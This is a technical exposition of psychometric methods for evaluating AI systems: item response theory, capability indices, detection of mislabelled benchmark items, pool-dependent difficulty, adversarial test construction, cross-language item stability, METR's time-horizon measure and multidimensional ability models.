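Comparing systems across benchmarks raises the problem of different items on a larger scale, because few systems have taken all the same benchmarks. An average over whichever tests a system happened to take would favour systems that took easy ones. The research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index with the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which treats each whole benchmark as a single item. The expected score of system *i* on benchmark *k* is

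$$s_{ik}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(C_i-D_k)}}$$

Here $C_i$ is the system's capability, $D_k$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_k$ is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. This is the two-parameter curve, except that it describes an average score instead of the chance of one right answer. Fitting it means finding the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the published ones. The zero point and unit of the capability scale are conventions, as they are for ability.

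Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 1 and have difficulties of 0 and 2. One system takes only the easier benchmark and scores 73%, which implies a capability of 1. Another takes only the harder one and scores 50%, which implies a capability of 2, so the system with the lower score is stronger. This conclusion depends on other systems having taken both benchmarks, because otherwise nobody could tell how much harder the second one is.

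The proof about Rasch totals is no reason to prefer a plain average here, because systems take different tests and the benchmarks differ in steepness. A capability index is more useful, but it also hides more information. Two systems with the same index may have different strengths, and an error in running a benchmark affects the estimate without leaving any trace at the item level.

In 2021, Song and Flach treated whole datasets as items and classifiers as the test takers. They argue that negative discrimination, which can be informative for a single item, makes much less sense for a dataset. On a dataset with no pattern to learn, strong and weak classifiers should do about equally well, so its discrimination should be near zero.

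A model of this kind can also predict a missing score. In the example, the first system should score about 27% on the harder benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) studies such predictions for 133 benchmarks using a method called BenchPress. It uses features of the benchmark and the system, along with how much several predictors disagree, to estimate how reliable each prediction is. An evaluator could use these estimates to decide which benchmarks still need a full run.

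## What it means when strong systems miss an item that weak ones get right

Averages, abilities and capability indices are all calculated on the assumption that the official answers are correct. If an official answer is wrong, a system that gives the right one is marked wrong. A common sign of such an error is that the strongest systems miss the item and weaker ones get it right, as happened with the noisy Cassini items. This pattern has other causes too, and in 2016 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues asked whether the problem or the best techniques were at fault.

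### One pattern with many causes

The simplest cause is a wrong official answer. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the official solution in effect gives one neighbour a single apple a day and gets 150. Other questions have more than one reasonable answer. In another GSM8K problem, a man hires a carriage for four hours. The first hour is free, the next costs $15, and each hour after that is "twice the cost". The official answer of $75 assumes two hours at $30. Most models, including the strongest, doubled the price every hour and answered $105.

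Grading software can cause the same pattern. Truong and colleagues found a GSM8K question for which the grader accepted $7 and rejected $7.00, so models lost credit for using the question's own notation. Graders can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that reviewers auditing SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, found many tasks whose tests would pass an incomplete fix.

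Strong systems can miss an item that weak ones get right even when the item is sound. A wrong option may mislead systems capable enough to recognize what makes it plausible, while weaker ones guess and are sometimes right. A weaker system may also have been trained on the answer, or the strongest systems may lack a skill that the item requires.

Truong and colleagues work out when a missing skill can have this effect. Suppose systems have several skills. The vector $\lambda_j$ lists how much each skill helps on item *j*, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the skills vary together across systems. Success on items *j* and *k* then tends to go together or pull apart according to the sign of

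$$\lambda_j^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\lambda_k$$

If systems that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others, and no skill hurts performance on any item, this expression can't be negative. But suppose item *j* needs only one skill, item *k* needs only another, and the two skills have a correlation of −0.5 across systems. With both skills measured in standard deviations, the expression equals −0.5. If most of the benchmark tests the second skill, item *j* will look faulty even though nothing is wrong with it.

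The response matrix often can't separate these causes, because different causes can give every entry the same probability. Suppose a question has two options, and weak systems match the official answer 50% of the time while strong ones match it 10% of the time. The weak systems are guessing in either case. If the official answer is wrong, the strong systems choose the correct answer 90% of the time. If it is right, the other option misleads them 90% of the time.

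Recording which option each system chose doesn't show whether the official answer is wrong or the strong systems share a mistake, because they agree with one another in both cases. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question on its test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Replacing the official answers with the majority's choices would have made them worse, unless the best model shared many of the benchmark's mistakes.

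### Two curves for every item

Land and Bikel built a method for finding items worth re-examining. They collected answers from 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can tell a better reply from a worse one. The others are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K. They chose the models so that the results of any two had a correlation below 0.8.

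Their method compares two explanations of each item's results:

1. Remove 137 items on which the most common answer was invalid or tied, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. This leaves 19,164.
2. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models clearly tended to do better. This keeps the most suspect items from distorting the abilities.
3. With those abilities fixed, fit each item with a curve on which the strongest systems always match the official answer.
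4. Fit the same item with a curve on which the strongest systems never match it.
5. Compare how well the two curves explain the results, and rank the items by the difference.

Both curves are versions of the four-parameter formula, with its ceiling *d* set to 1 or 0:

$$P_{d=1} = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} \qquad\qquad P_{d=0} = \frac{c}{1+e^{a(\theta-b)}}$$

The curve on the left rises from *c* to 1 as ability increases, and the one on the right falls from *c* to 0. The fitting software chooses *a*, *b* and *c* separately for each. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability of the observed results, averaged over the models, an item's score is

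$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

A positive score means the falling curve fits better. Suppose 10 weak models and 10 strong ones answer the two-option question above, and five weak models and one strong model match the official answer. The falling curve can pass through both success rates, 50% and 10%, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.509. The rising curve can't go down, so its best fit is flat at the overall rate of 30%, which gives −0.611. The score is therefore about 0.10, and Land and Bikel would flag the item.

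Another approach was to fit the ceiling freely and look for low values. This worked less well because most fitted ceilings were very close to 0 or 1, which left little basis for ranking items. The software could also return a poor fit. It gave one mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73, although the falling curve fit the item's results better.

### Testing the result

The comparison flagged 874 items. To check them, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 other models' arguments for and against each official answer, then asked it to classify the item as mislabelled, correct or subjective. GPT-5.4 classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. But the rest numbered more than 18,000, so that 3% is about 550 items, and the comparison missed roughly four in ten of the items GPT-5.4 put in those two classes.

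The table compares the method with simpler ways of ranking the same items. The first two columns of figures leave out subjective items.

| Ranking method | Mislabelled, top 100 | Mislabelled, top 200 | Mislabelled or subjective, top 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve against falling curve | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Disagreement among the ten best models | 89% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Low correlation with results on other items | 98% | 88% | 67.2% |
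| Low fitted ceiling | 95% | 87% | 73.8% |
| Disagreement among all models | 80% | 73.5% | 66.2% |

Ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the official answer finds 183 errors in the top 200, while fitting two curves to every item finds 190. Most of the signal therefore comes from the best models disagreeing with the benchmark. The advantage of the curves also depends on the number of models. With 29 models, precision in the top 100 was 90.0% for the curves and 86.2% for the count. With seven models, it was 71.0% for the curves and 75.0% for the count, although the count then used all seven models instead of the best ten. An evaluator with results from only a few systems has little reason to prefer the curves.

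The labels are a bigger concern. GPT-5.4 was one of the 114 models, but removing it barely changed the ranking. Land and Bikel acknowledge that this doesn't rule out mistakes shared by many models. Their method flags items on which strong models reject the official answer, and the judge was a strong model reading other strong models' arguments. The 95% figure therefore partly measures agreement among strong models.

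The researchers' reading of the items is better evidence. Outside GPQA Diamond, they reviewed every item with a score above 0.05, and many of the errors are obvious. In one item, a user asks for a program, and the official "better" reply only restates the request in a sentence. Other errors came from older benchmarks. MMLU-Pro's makers introduced a wrong official answer to a calculus question when they expanded it to ten options, and JudgeBench later inherited the mistake. The correct answer is 209.1 metres.

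Land and Bikel counted all six flagged items from GPQA Diamond as false alarms because experts had written and checked the questions. On such items, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option. Even so, the official answer may be debatable. One of the six asks which of four data problems are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics. The official answer is two of them, and the strong models that disagreed mostly chose three.

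### Success on broken items

A list of wrong official answers can also help to find systems that were trained on a test's items. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, agreed with 78% of the flagged answers, while its peers agreed with 38%. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets, which come from the same sources as the benchmarks. The higher agreement appeared only on the tests of judging replies, not on the factual tests. Land and Bikel had no access to the training data, so they couldn't check whether it contained the flagged items.

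OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a clearer case. GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. A response matrix would record only a 1 for this task, but the reasoning shows that the answer probably came from training data.

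### Other audits and their effect on rankings

Other audits found many faulty items among those that strong systems miss. Truong and colleagues flagged 50 items in each of nine benchmarks, mainly by looking for items whose results conflicted with those on other items. Reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items, depending on the benchmark. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too.

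In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 of the 308 cases to faulty questions or official answers, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. For four of the benchmarks, they examined only questions on which every attempt had failed, so these shares don't describe the benchmarks as a whole.

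Correcting a benchmark's errors can change some rankings much more than others. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterwards. Most models do well on that test, so a few wrongly marked answers can move a model many places. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, and found that 16 systems moved by five places on average and by as many as nine. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that about 37% of BIRD's tasks contain annotation errors, and that accuracy gaps within 5.09% are too small to tell two systems apart.

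Rankings moved much less on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that about a third of the images ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet had no correct official label. After rescoring, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The type of fault also seems to matter. *BenchMarker* (2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that removing badly written questions changed rankings more than removing random ones. Removing questions that were available online, or that models could answer through shortcuts, changed rankings no more than random removal did.

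### Whether to delete the misfits

Deleting every suspect item without reading it raises strong systems' scores whether or not the items are faulty, because the method selects items that those systems fail. Automatic deletion is quick, and most of the items may well be faulty, but by GPT-5.4's labels, 19% of the 874 flagged items, or about 166, were sound. If those labels are right, automatic deletion would remove about 166 items that show real weaknesses in the strongest models.

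The physics audit found examples of such weaknesses. In one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 on all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the landing points of a projectile's fragments. The fragments can land at different times, so the rule needs a further assumption. A developer would want to know about both mistakes, and deleting every question that the model persistently missed would hide them.

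Removing questions from a test, even carefully, can account for most of the improvement in a score. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of the 202 questions. Its average number of accepted answers per attempt fell from about 96 to 91, so the rise came entirely from the smaller number of questions. The new score may still be fairer, but that depends on whether they were right to remove the 86. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 questions and removed only one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. This rise is stronger evidence of the model's skill because nearly all the questions remained, although the repairs may also have made some questions easier.

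Land and Bikel say that their scores identify items for review and should not be used to change official answers automatically. Truong and colleagues also send flagged items to experts. Checking items takes more work than deleting them, but it can preserve a benchmark's difficulty. Guo started with 5,735 images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept only the 444 that showed nothing but the labelled class according to two separate relabelling projects. A different group of 36 models scored 22% on the full set and still only 44% on the verified images. An evaluator can report scores with and without any items that nobody has time to check.

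### Items that every system passes or fails

None of these comparisons works on an item where every system gets the same result. Such an item doesn't help show which system is better, so researchers usually drop it before fitting. Land and Bikel's filter for identical answers removed 8% of their items. Most were items every model got right, and many came from safety tests. In the easiest safety subset of RM-Bench, their filters removed 359 of 1,050 items.

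Dropping these items does little harm if the only aim is to rank the systems, but it can hide a danger the systems share. Suppose every system fails the same 80 items in a 1,000-item safety test, and one system passes the other 920. That system scores 92% on the full test and 100% once the 80 items are dropped. An ability estimate based on the remaining items would rank it first and show no sign of the 80 failures. The plain average includes those failures, but it doesn't show that every other system fails the same items.

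Shared failure matters most when people use one system to check another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Consulting all three was therefore little better than consulting one. Measures of shared error can also miss mistakes that every system makes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer and calculates the expected level from the other models' wrong answers. If all the models make the same mistake, the expected level already includes it, so the mistake may not show up as shared error.

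Items that every system fails need checking too, because many have wrong reference answers. Land and Bikel read all 27 items that every generative model missed and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five subjective, which leaves no clear case of a shared weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed the multiple-choice statistics exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong official answers, and the others were hard, depended on an image or referred to an earlier question that the models hadn't seen.

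All 66 of Guo's main image classifiers missed 1,892 ImageNet images. Of the 1,833 that human relabellers could decide on, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 204 images, or 11%, showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier could identify. A ranking of the 66 classifiers could not have revealed these real failures, and finding them took a complete relabelling of the images.

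In a medical test, the share of real failures may be higher. Every system failed the same 11 of the 32 patient cases in *ClinEdge*. An IRT analysis would drop these cases, though they may matter most to a hospital deciding whether to use any of the systems.

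## Whether difficulty belongs to the item or to the systems tested

An IRT model fitted to the *ClinEdge* results would assign infinite difficulty to the 11 cases that every system failed. If a later system solves a few of them, their estimated difficulty will fall even though the cases haven't changed. José Hernández-Orallo raises this objection to standard IRT in his part of the conference tutorial by Lalor and colleagues. He calls the method "populational" because it estimates difficulty from a pool of systems, so the measured ability of one system depends on which others the evaluator included.

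### What changes with the pool

Suppose an item has difficulty 0 in the Rasch model, so that systems of ability 0 solve it 50% of the time and systems of ability 1 solve it 73% of the time. One evaluator tests only systems of ability 0, and another tests only systems of ability 1. Both follow the usual convention of setting the average ability in their own pool to 0. The first evaluator gets a difficulty of 0 for the item, while the second, whose systems solve it 73% of the time, gets −1. A system with an ability of 1 on the first scale has an ability of 0 on the second.

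If the Rasch model holds, only the zero point has moved. For any system, the odds of solving item 1 alone instead of item 2 alone are

$$\frac{P_1(1-P_2)}{P_2(1-P_1)}=e^{b_2-b_1}$$

The system's ability cancels out, just as the item's difficulty did in the comparison of systems K and L. Strong and weak pools should therefore give the same distance between two items, apart from sampling error. The gap in instance hardness, however, depends on the pool's ability. Items of difficulty 0 and 1 have failure rates of 50% and 73% among systems of ability 0, but 5% and 12% among systems of ability 3.

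An evaluator can use anchor items, which both pools answer, to correct a shift in the zero point. The table gives invented difficulties for three anchor items in three pools.

| Anchor item | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 2 after adding 1 | Pool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The anchors are on average one unit easier in pool 2 than in pool 1, so adding 1 to every difficulty and ability from pool 2 puts the estimates from both pools on the same scale, including those for items that only one pool answered.

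This correction doesn't work for pool 3. The anchors have the same average difficulty there as in pool 1, so there is no shift to correct, but their order is reversed. Neither adding a constant nor stretching the scale, which the two-parameter model also allows, can restore the order. Such a reversal could happen if item 1 were a long multiplication and item 3 a question about a photograph. Pool 1 might contain models that can use a calculator but interpret images poorly, and pool 3 might contain image models without a calculator. Which item is harder would then depend on the systems tested.

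### Pools of AI systems

An exam board can define its population, such as all fifteen-year-olds in a country, and draw a sample from it. Hernández-Orallo objects that the population of AI systems is often "too volatile/arbitrary" for this. In practice, evaluators use the systems they can afford to run or already have records for. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used the highest-ranked instruction-tuned models on a leaderboard that had fewer than 20 billion parameters and worked with the researchers' software. It warns that larger models might rank the items differently by difficulty and discrimination.

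They also checked how much their estimates depended on which of these models were in the pool. They split the 102 models that had taken a mathematics test into random halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. The two halves' rankings of the items by discrimination had an average correlation of 0.61. The researchers call this strong agreement, but an individual item's rank could still differ considerably between halves. Both halves also contained the same kind of model, so the check provides little evidence about a pool of a different kind.

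Near-copies of a model can also distort estimates of difficulty. Developers often release many versions of one model, and outsiders fine-tune it into many more. Suppose that, of ten unrelated systems, five solve only item 1 and five solve only item 2. By the formula above, the items are equally difficult. The evaluator then adds ten fine-tuned versions of a system that solves only item 1, all with the same results as the original. The count is now 15 to 5, so item 2 appears harder by $\ln(15/5)=1.10$. The standard error is 0.52, so the difference looks statistically significant, although the copies have added almost no information. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by leaving out closely correlated models.

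Pools of AI systems also go out of date quickly. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) cites estimates that models took 15 years to surpass people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but six on ImageNet, two on the first version of SQuAD and one on GLUE, a collection of language tests. To put a new item on an old scale, an evaluator would normally have to run the old systems on it, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) point out that some may no longer be accessible.

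### Items selected because a system failed them

When scores on a benchmark approach their maximum, its makers may look for new items that a current system gets wrong. This method, called adversarial selection, ties the items to that system's errors. Suppose two systems each solve half of a large set of candidate items, and their errors are independent. If the makers keep only the items that the first system fails, the first scores 0% and the second still scores about 50%. A near-copy of the first system would also score close to 0%.

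Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied three common ways of building tests around one system's failures, including filtering out easy examples and altering existing ones. Hernández-Orallo considers it circular to estimate the difficulty of items in these tests from the results of a pool of systems. The failures of the system used to build the test determine which items enter it, and if that system is also in the pool, the same failures raise the items' estimated difficulty.

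Mehrbakhsh and colleagues propose a correction for tests that contain too many hard items. A test score is an average of the accuracies at each difficulty level, weighted by each level's share of the items. An evaluator can therefore measure the accuracies on the adversarial test and average them using the original test's shares. For example, a system that solves 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones scores 66% on an adversarial test in which 40% of the items are easy. If 80% of the original items were easy, the corrected estimate is 82%.

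To test the correction, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues used three sets of images and defined an image's difficulty as its average error across earlier models. They kept a quarter of each set as the original distribution and made an adversarial version by combining images from this quarter with the hardest of the rest. They then trained a simple neural network and a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on the adversarial versions. The table gives four of the results. Fashion-MNIST consists of pictures of clothing.

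| Images and network | How they chose the hard images | Score on adversarial test | Corrected estimate | Actual score on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Hardest overall | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, simple | Hardest overall | 26.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple | Hardest overall | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple | Hardest, with equal numbers per class | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

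In the first three rows, the correction recovers the original score to within a percentage point. In the last row, the corrected score is nearly four points too high because balancing the classes changed the mix of images within each difficulty level, and the correction only works if that mix stays the same.

Many adversarial benchmarks don't meet this condition. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark makers often construct or select hard items in a very particular way, and that the original score can't be recovered if nobody can trace how this changed the mix of items. The correction also needs a pool of models to define difficulty. They say this pool should contain only models built with techniques that predate the adversarial selection, which removes the circularity but ties the scale to older systems.

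### The same items in other languages

Translation can test how far an item's difficulty depends on its content. In November 2026, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reported results from 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and from 103 models on Global MMLU, with 400 questions in each of seven languages. The researchers fitted separate IRT models for each language and compared the item rankings across languages.

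The measure of agreement is Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and would average one divided by the number of languages if they were unrelated. For Global MMLU, the table gives the range over six subject areas.

| Item property | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch model) | 0.544 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Guessing (three-parameter model) | 0.408 | 0.365 to 0.547 |
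| Discrimination (two-parameter model) | 0.185 | 0.134 to 0.319 |
| Expected for unrelated rankings | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, but discrimination hardly carried over at all. On MGSM, discrimination rankings had an average correlation of 0.10 between two languages, compared with 0.61 between random halves of the pool within one language. Estimation noise therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The correlation for difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

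The researchers then looked for individual items that had become easier or harder relative to English, using as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. After this adjustment, an average of 48.3% of the other MGSM items and 31.8% of the other Global MMLU items still showed a significant shift. The average size of the shift on MGSM was 1.14 units, enough to change a 50% chance of success to 76% or 24%. These percentages of shifted items exclude the anchors, which were chosen for their stability. If none of the anchors shifted, about 36% of all MGSM items would show a significant shift.

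The same systems answered every version, so differences in which systems were tested can't explain these results. But a model that is strong in English may be weak in Swahili, so translating an item also changes the abilities it tests. Translation errors may also have made some items harder.

The choice of IRT model matters when an evaluator selects items in one language to rank models in another. One study compared model rankings from half of the Global MMLU items with rankings from the full benchmark. For models left out of the fitting, the median correlation was 0.877 with items chosen using the Rasch model, 0.777 with the two-parameter model and 0.729 with the three-parameter model. Choosing items by their average accuracy worked just as well as using the Rasch model, with a correlation of 0.879.

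### Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines

Demand ratings are one way to describe an item without a pool of AI systems. Another is to measure how hard people find it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues define a good difficulty measure as one that predicts which of two items a typical system is more likely to solve. They note that the measure is centred on humans if the reference population is people, and on AI if it is a set of AI techniques. Human difficulty doesn't change when a developer releases a new model, but it is useful for evaluating AI only if it predicts where AI systems fail.

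*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports that items people found easy were generally easier for language models too. But even large models trained to follow instructions made some errors at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. They were also less likely than earlier models to avoid a question, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. A user who saw such a model solve a hard problem therefore couldn't safely assume that it would solve an easy one.

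Questions meant to be difficult for models can be more difficult for people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) compares people and models on sets of such questions, using 1,839 responses from 172 people. On one of the sets, Bamboogle, the models did better than the people.

Later models are far stronger, but people's sense of what is easy still doesn't fully predict which errors the models make. GPT-5.6-Sol's mistake with reciprocals in the physics audit is one example. The largest body of evidence on later models comes from software tasks, where how hard a task is for humans predicts model success fairly well.

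### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, treat this as an application of IRT in which human time provides the scale. METR's original procedure works as follows:

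1. Write tasks with clear instructions and an automatic scoring program.
2. Have skilled people attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and take the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.
3. Run the AI system several times on each task.
4. Fit a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time.
5. Find the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

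For system *j* and a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta_j\log_2 t$$

so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$ minutes. With $\alpha$ = 3 and $\beta$ = 0.6, the horizon is 32 minutes. The system has a 65% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 35% chance of completing a 64-minute one. For an 80% chance of success, the task can't be longer than about six minutes. A horizon of 32 minutes therefore doesn't mean that the system can reliably do half an hour of work. It also has nothing to do with how long the system itself takes.

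In this version, METR fits each system's curve separately, so adding or removing other AI systems doesn't affect its horizon. Time is also easier to interpret than an IRT ability score, which has no natural unit.

When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

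Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Measuring difficulty by human completion time replaces the pool of AI systems with a pool of people, and the result also depends on who those people are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They had little or no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone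 who already knew the code might need much less time.

Measured times are also scarce for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the set METR used before November had no usable measured time, so METR relied on an expert's value. In January, METR (2026) had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks and had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Although the systems themselves were the same, the new set and smaller changes in the testing software lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%.

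Human times are uncertain even where METR has measured them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis with this uncertainty included. METR counts only successful attempts, so a task that many people fail can look shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 10 hours would become about 4 or 23 hours.

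The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all human times are too low by the same factor, so are all horizons, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate could be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

The method also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In March, METR (2026) had not yet fully explored relaxing this assumption but thought doing so was relatively unlikely to move results beyond their margins of error. In October, Nguyen and Fithian relaxed it using results from 26 AI systems. They let difficulty rise with human time along a curve of any shape, as long as the curve was the same for every system.

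In a reanalysis of METR's time horizons, difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rose roughly steadily elsewhere. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's original margins of error. The changes mainly affect systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same predictions.

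Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability on a Rasch scale, without converting it into time. With a suitable zero point and unit, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons for leading systems ($R^2$ = 0.996). Human time gives the scale a meaningful unit but leaves the differences between systems about the same as on a pool-based scale. The revised method also depends on the pool again, because it uses the results of all 26 systems to estimate how human time relates to difficulty.

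The time people take to complete a task leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular system. In 83% of cases where a system attempted the same task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time. If human completion time and the system's general ability alone determined its chance of success, only about 60% of cases should have been that consistent. Some tasks must therefore suit a system much better or worse than their human completion time suggests.

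Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR that found only a low correlation between the two in video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### When a relative scale is enough

Someone choosing among available systems doesn't need a permanent scale of difficulty, because moving the zero point changes every system's ability score by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

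Developers usually try many techniques before they deploy one. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that developers can reuse the results of the rejected systems to estimate difficulty. These systems are a less arbitrary pool than a sample from a leaderboard, because they are the actual alternatives to the deployed system. Their results also help identify unexpected failures. If a capable system fails an item that most of the alternatives solve, the developer has a reason to look for a specific fault.

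Even for this purpose, the items must have roughly the same order of difficulty for all the candidates, and near-copies can still distort the estimates. A hospital also can't tell from a relative scale whether the best candidate is good enough to use. It can't tell whether this year's systems are better than last year's either, unless the two evaluations share some systems or items.

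## Whether one ability is enough

A single scale of difficulty works only if the items have roughly the same order of difficulty for every system. In that case, one number per system explains most of the response matrix, and an overall score loses little information. If systems are good at different kinds of item, an overall score mixes several abilities, and two systems may earn the same score by doing well on different kinds of item.

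*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that applications of IRT to language models had rarely used more than one ability per system. Since then, several groups have tested whether one ability is enough, mainly on safety benchmarks.

### A model with two abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each system several abilities and each item a separate weight for each of them. With two abilities, the chance of success is

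$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2-d)}}$$

The weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ show how much the item relies on each ability, and $d$ is the item's difficulty term. Suppose the first ability is arithmetic and the second is reading. System M scores 1.5 in arithmetic and −0.5 in reading, and system N scores 0.5 in both. The table gives their chances of answering three invented items correctly, with $d$ = 0 for each item.

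| Item | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | System M | System N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both abilities equally | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Needs only arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 82% | 62% |
| Needs only reading | 0 | 1 | 38% | 62% |

A one-ability model with positive discriminations can't fit all three rows, because it gives the more able system the better chance on every item. On a test containing only items like the first, M and N would tie, and one number would describe each system well. On a mixed test, which system scores higher depends on how many items of each kind the test includes.

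The proof that a Rasch total contains all the information about ability also fails in this model, because the answers affect the estimates through two weighted totals, $\sum_j a_{1j}x_j$ and $\sum_j a_{2j}x_j$, and a single score can't preserve both.

Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. A system with abilities of 5 and −4 also has a 73% chance of getting the first item right, which is hard to believe if the item is a word problem that the system can barely read. Lalor and colleagues contrast this with non-compensatory models, in which a high ability can't make up for a low one. If the model multiplied a separate curve for each ability, as the measurement layout for addition did, the chance on the first item would be 39% for N, 31% for M and 2% for the system with abilities of 5 and −4.

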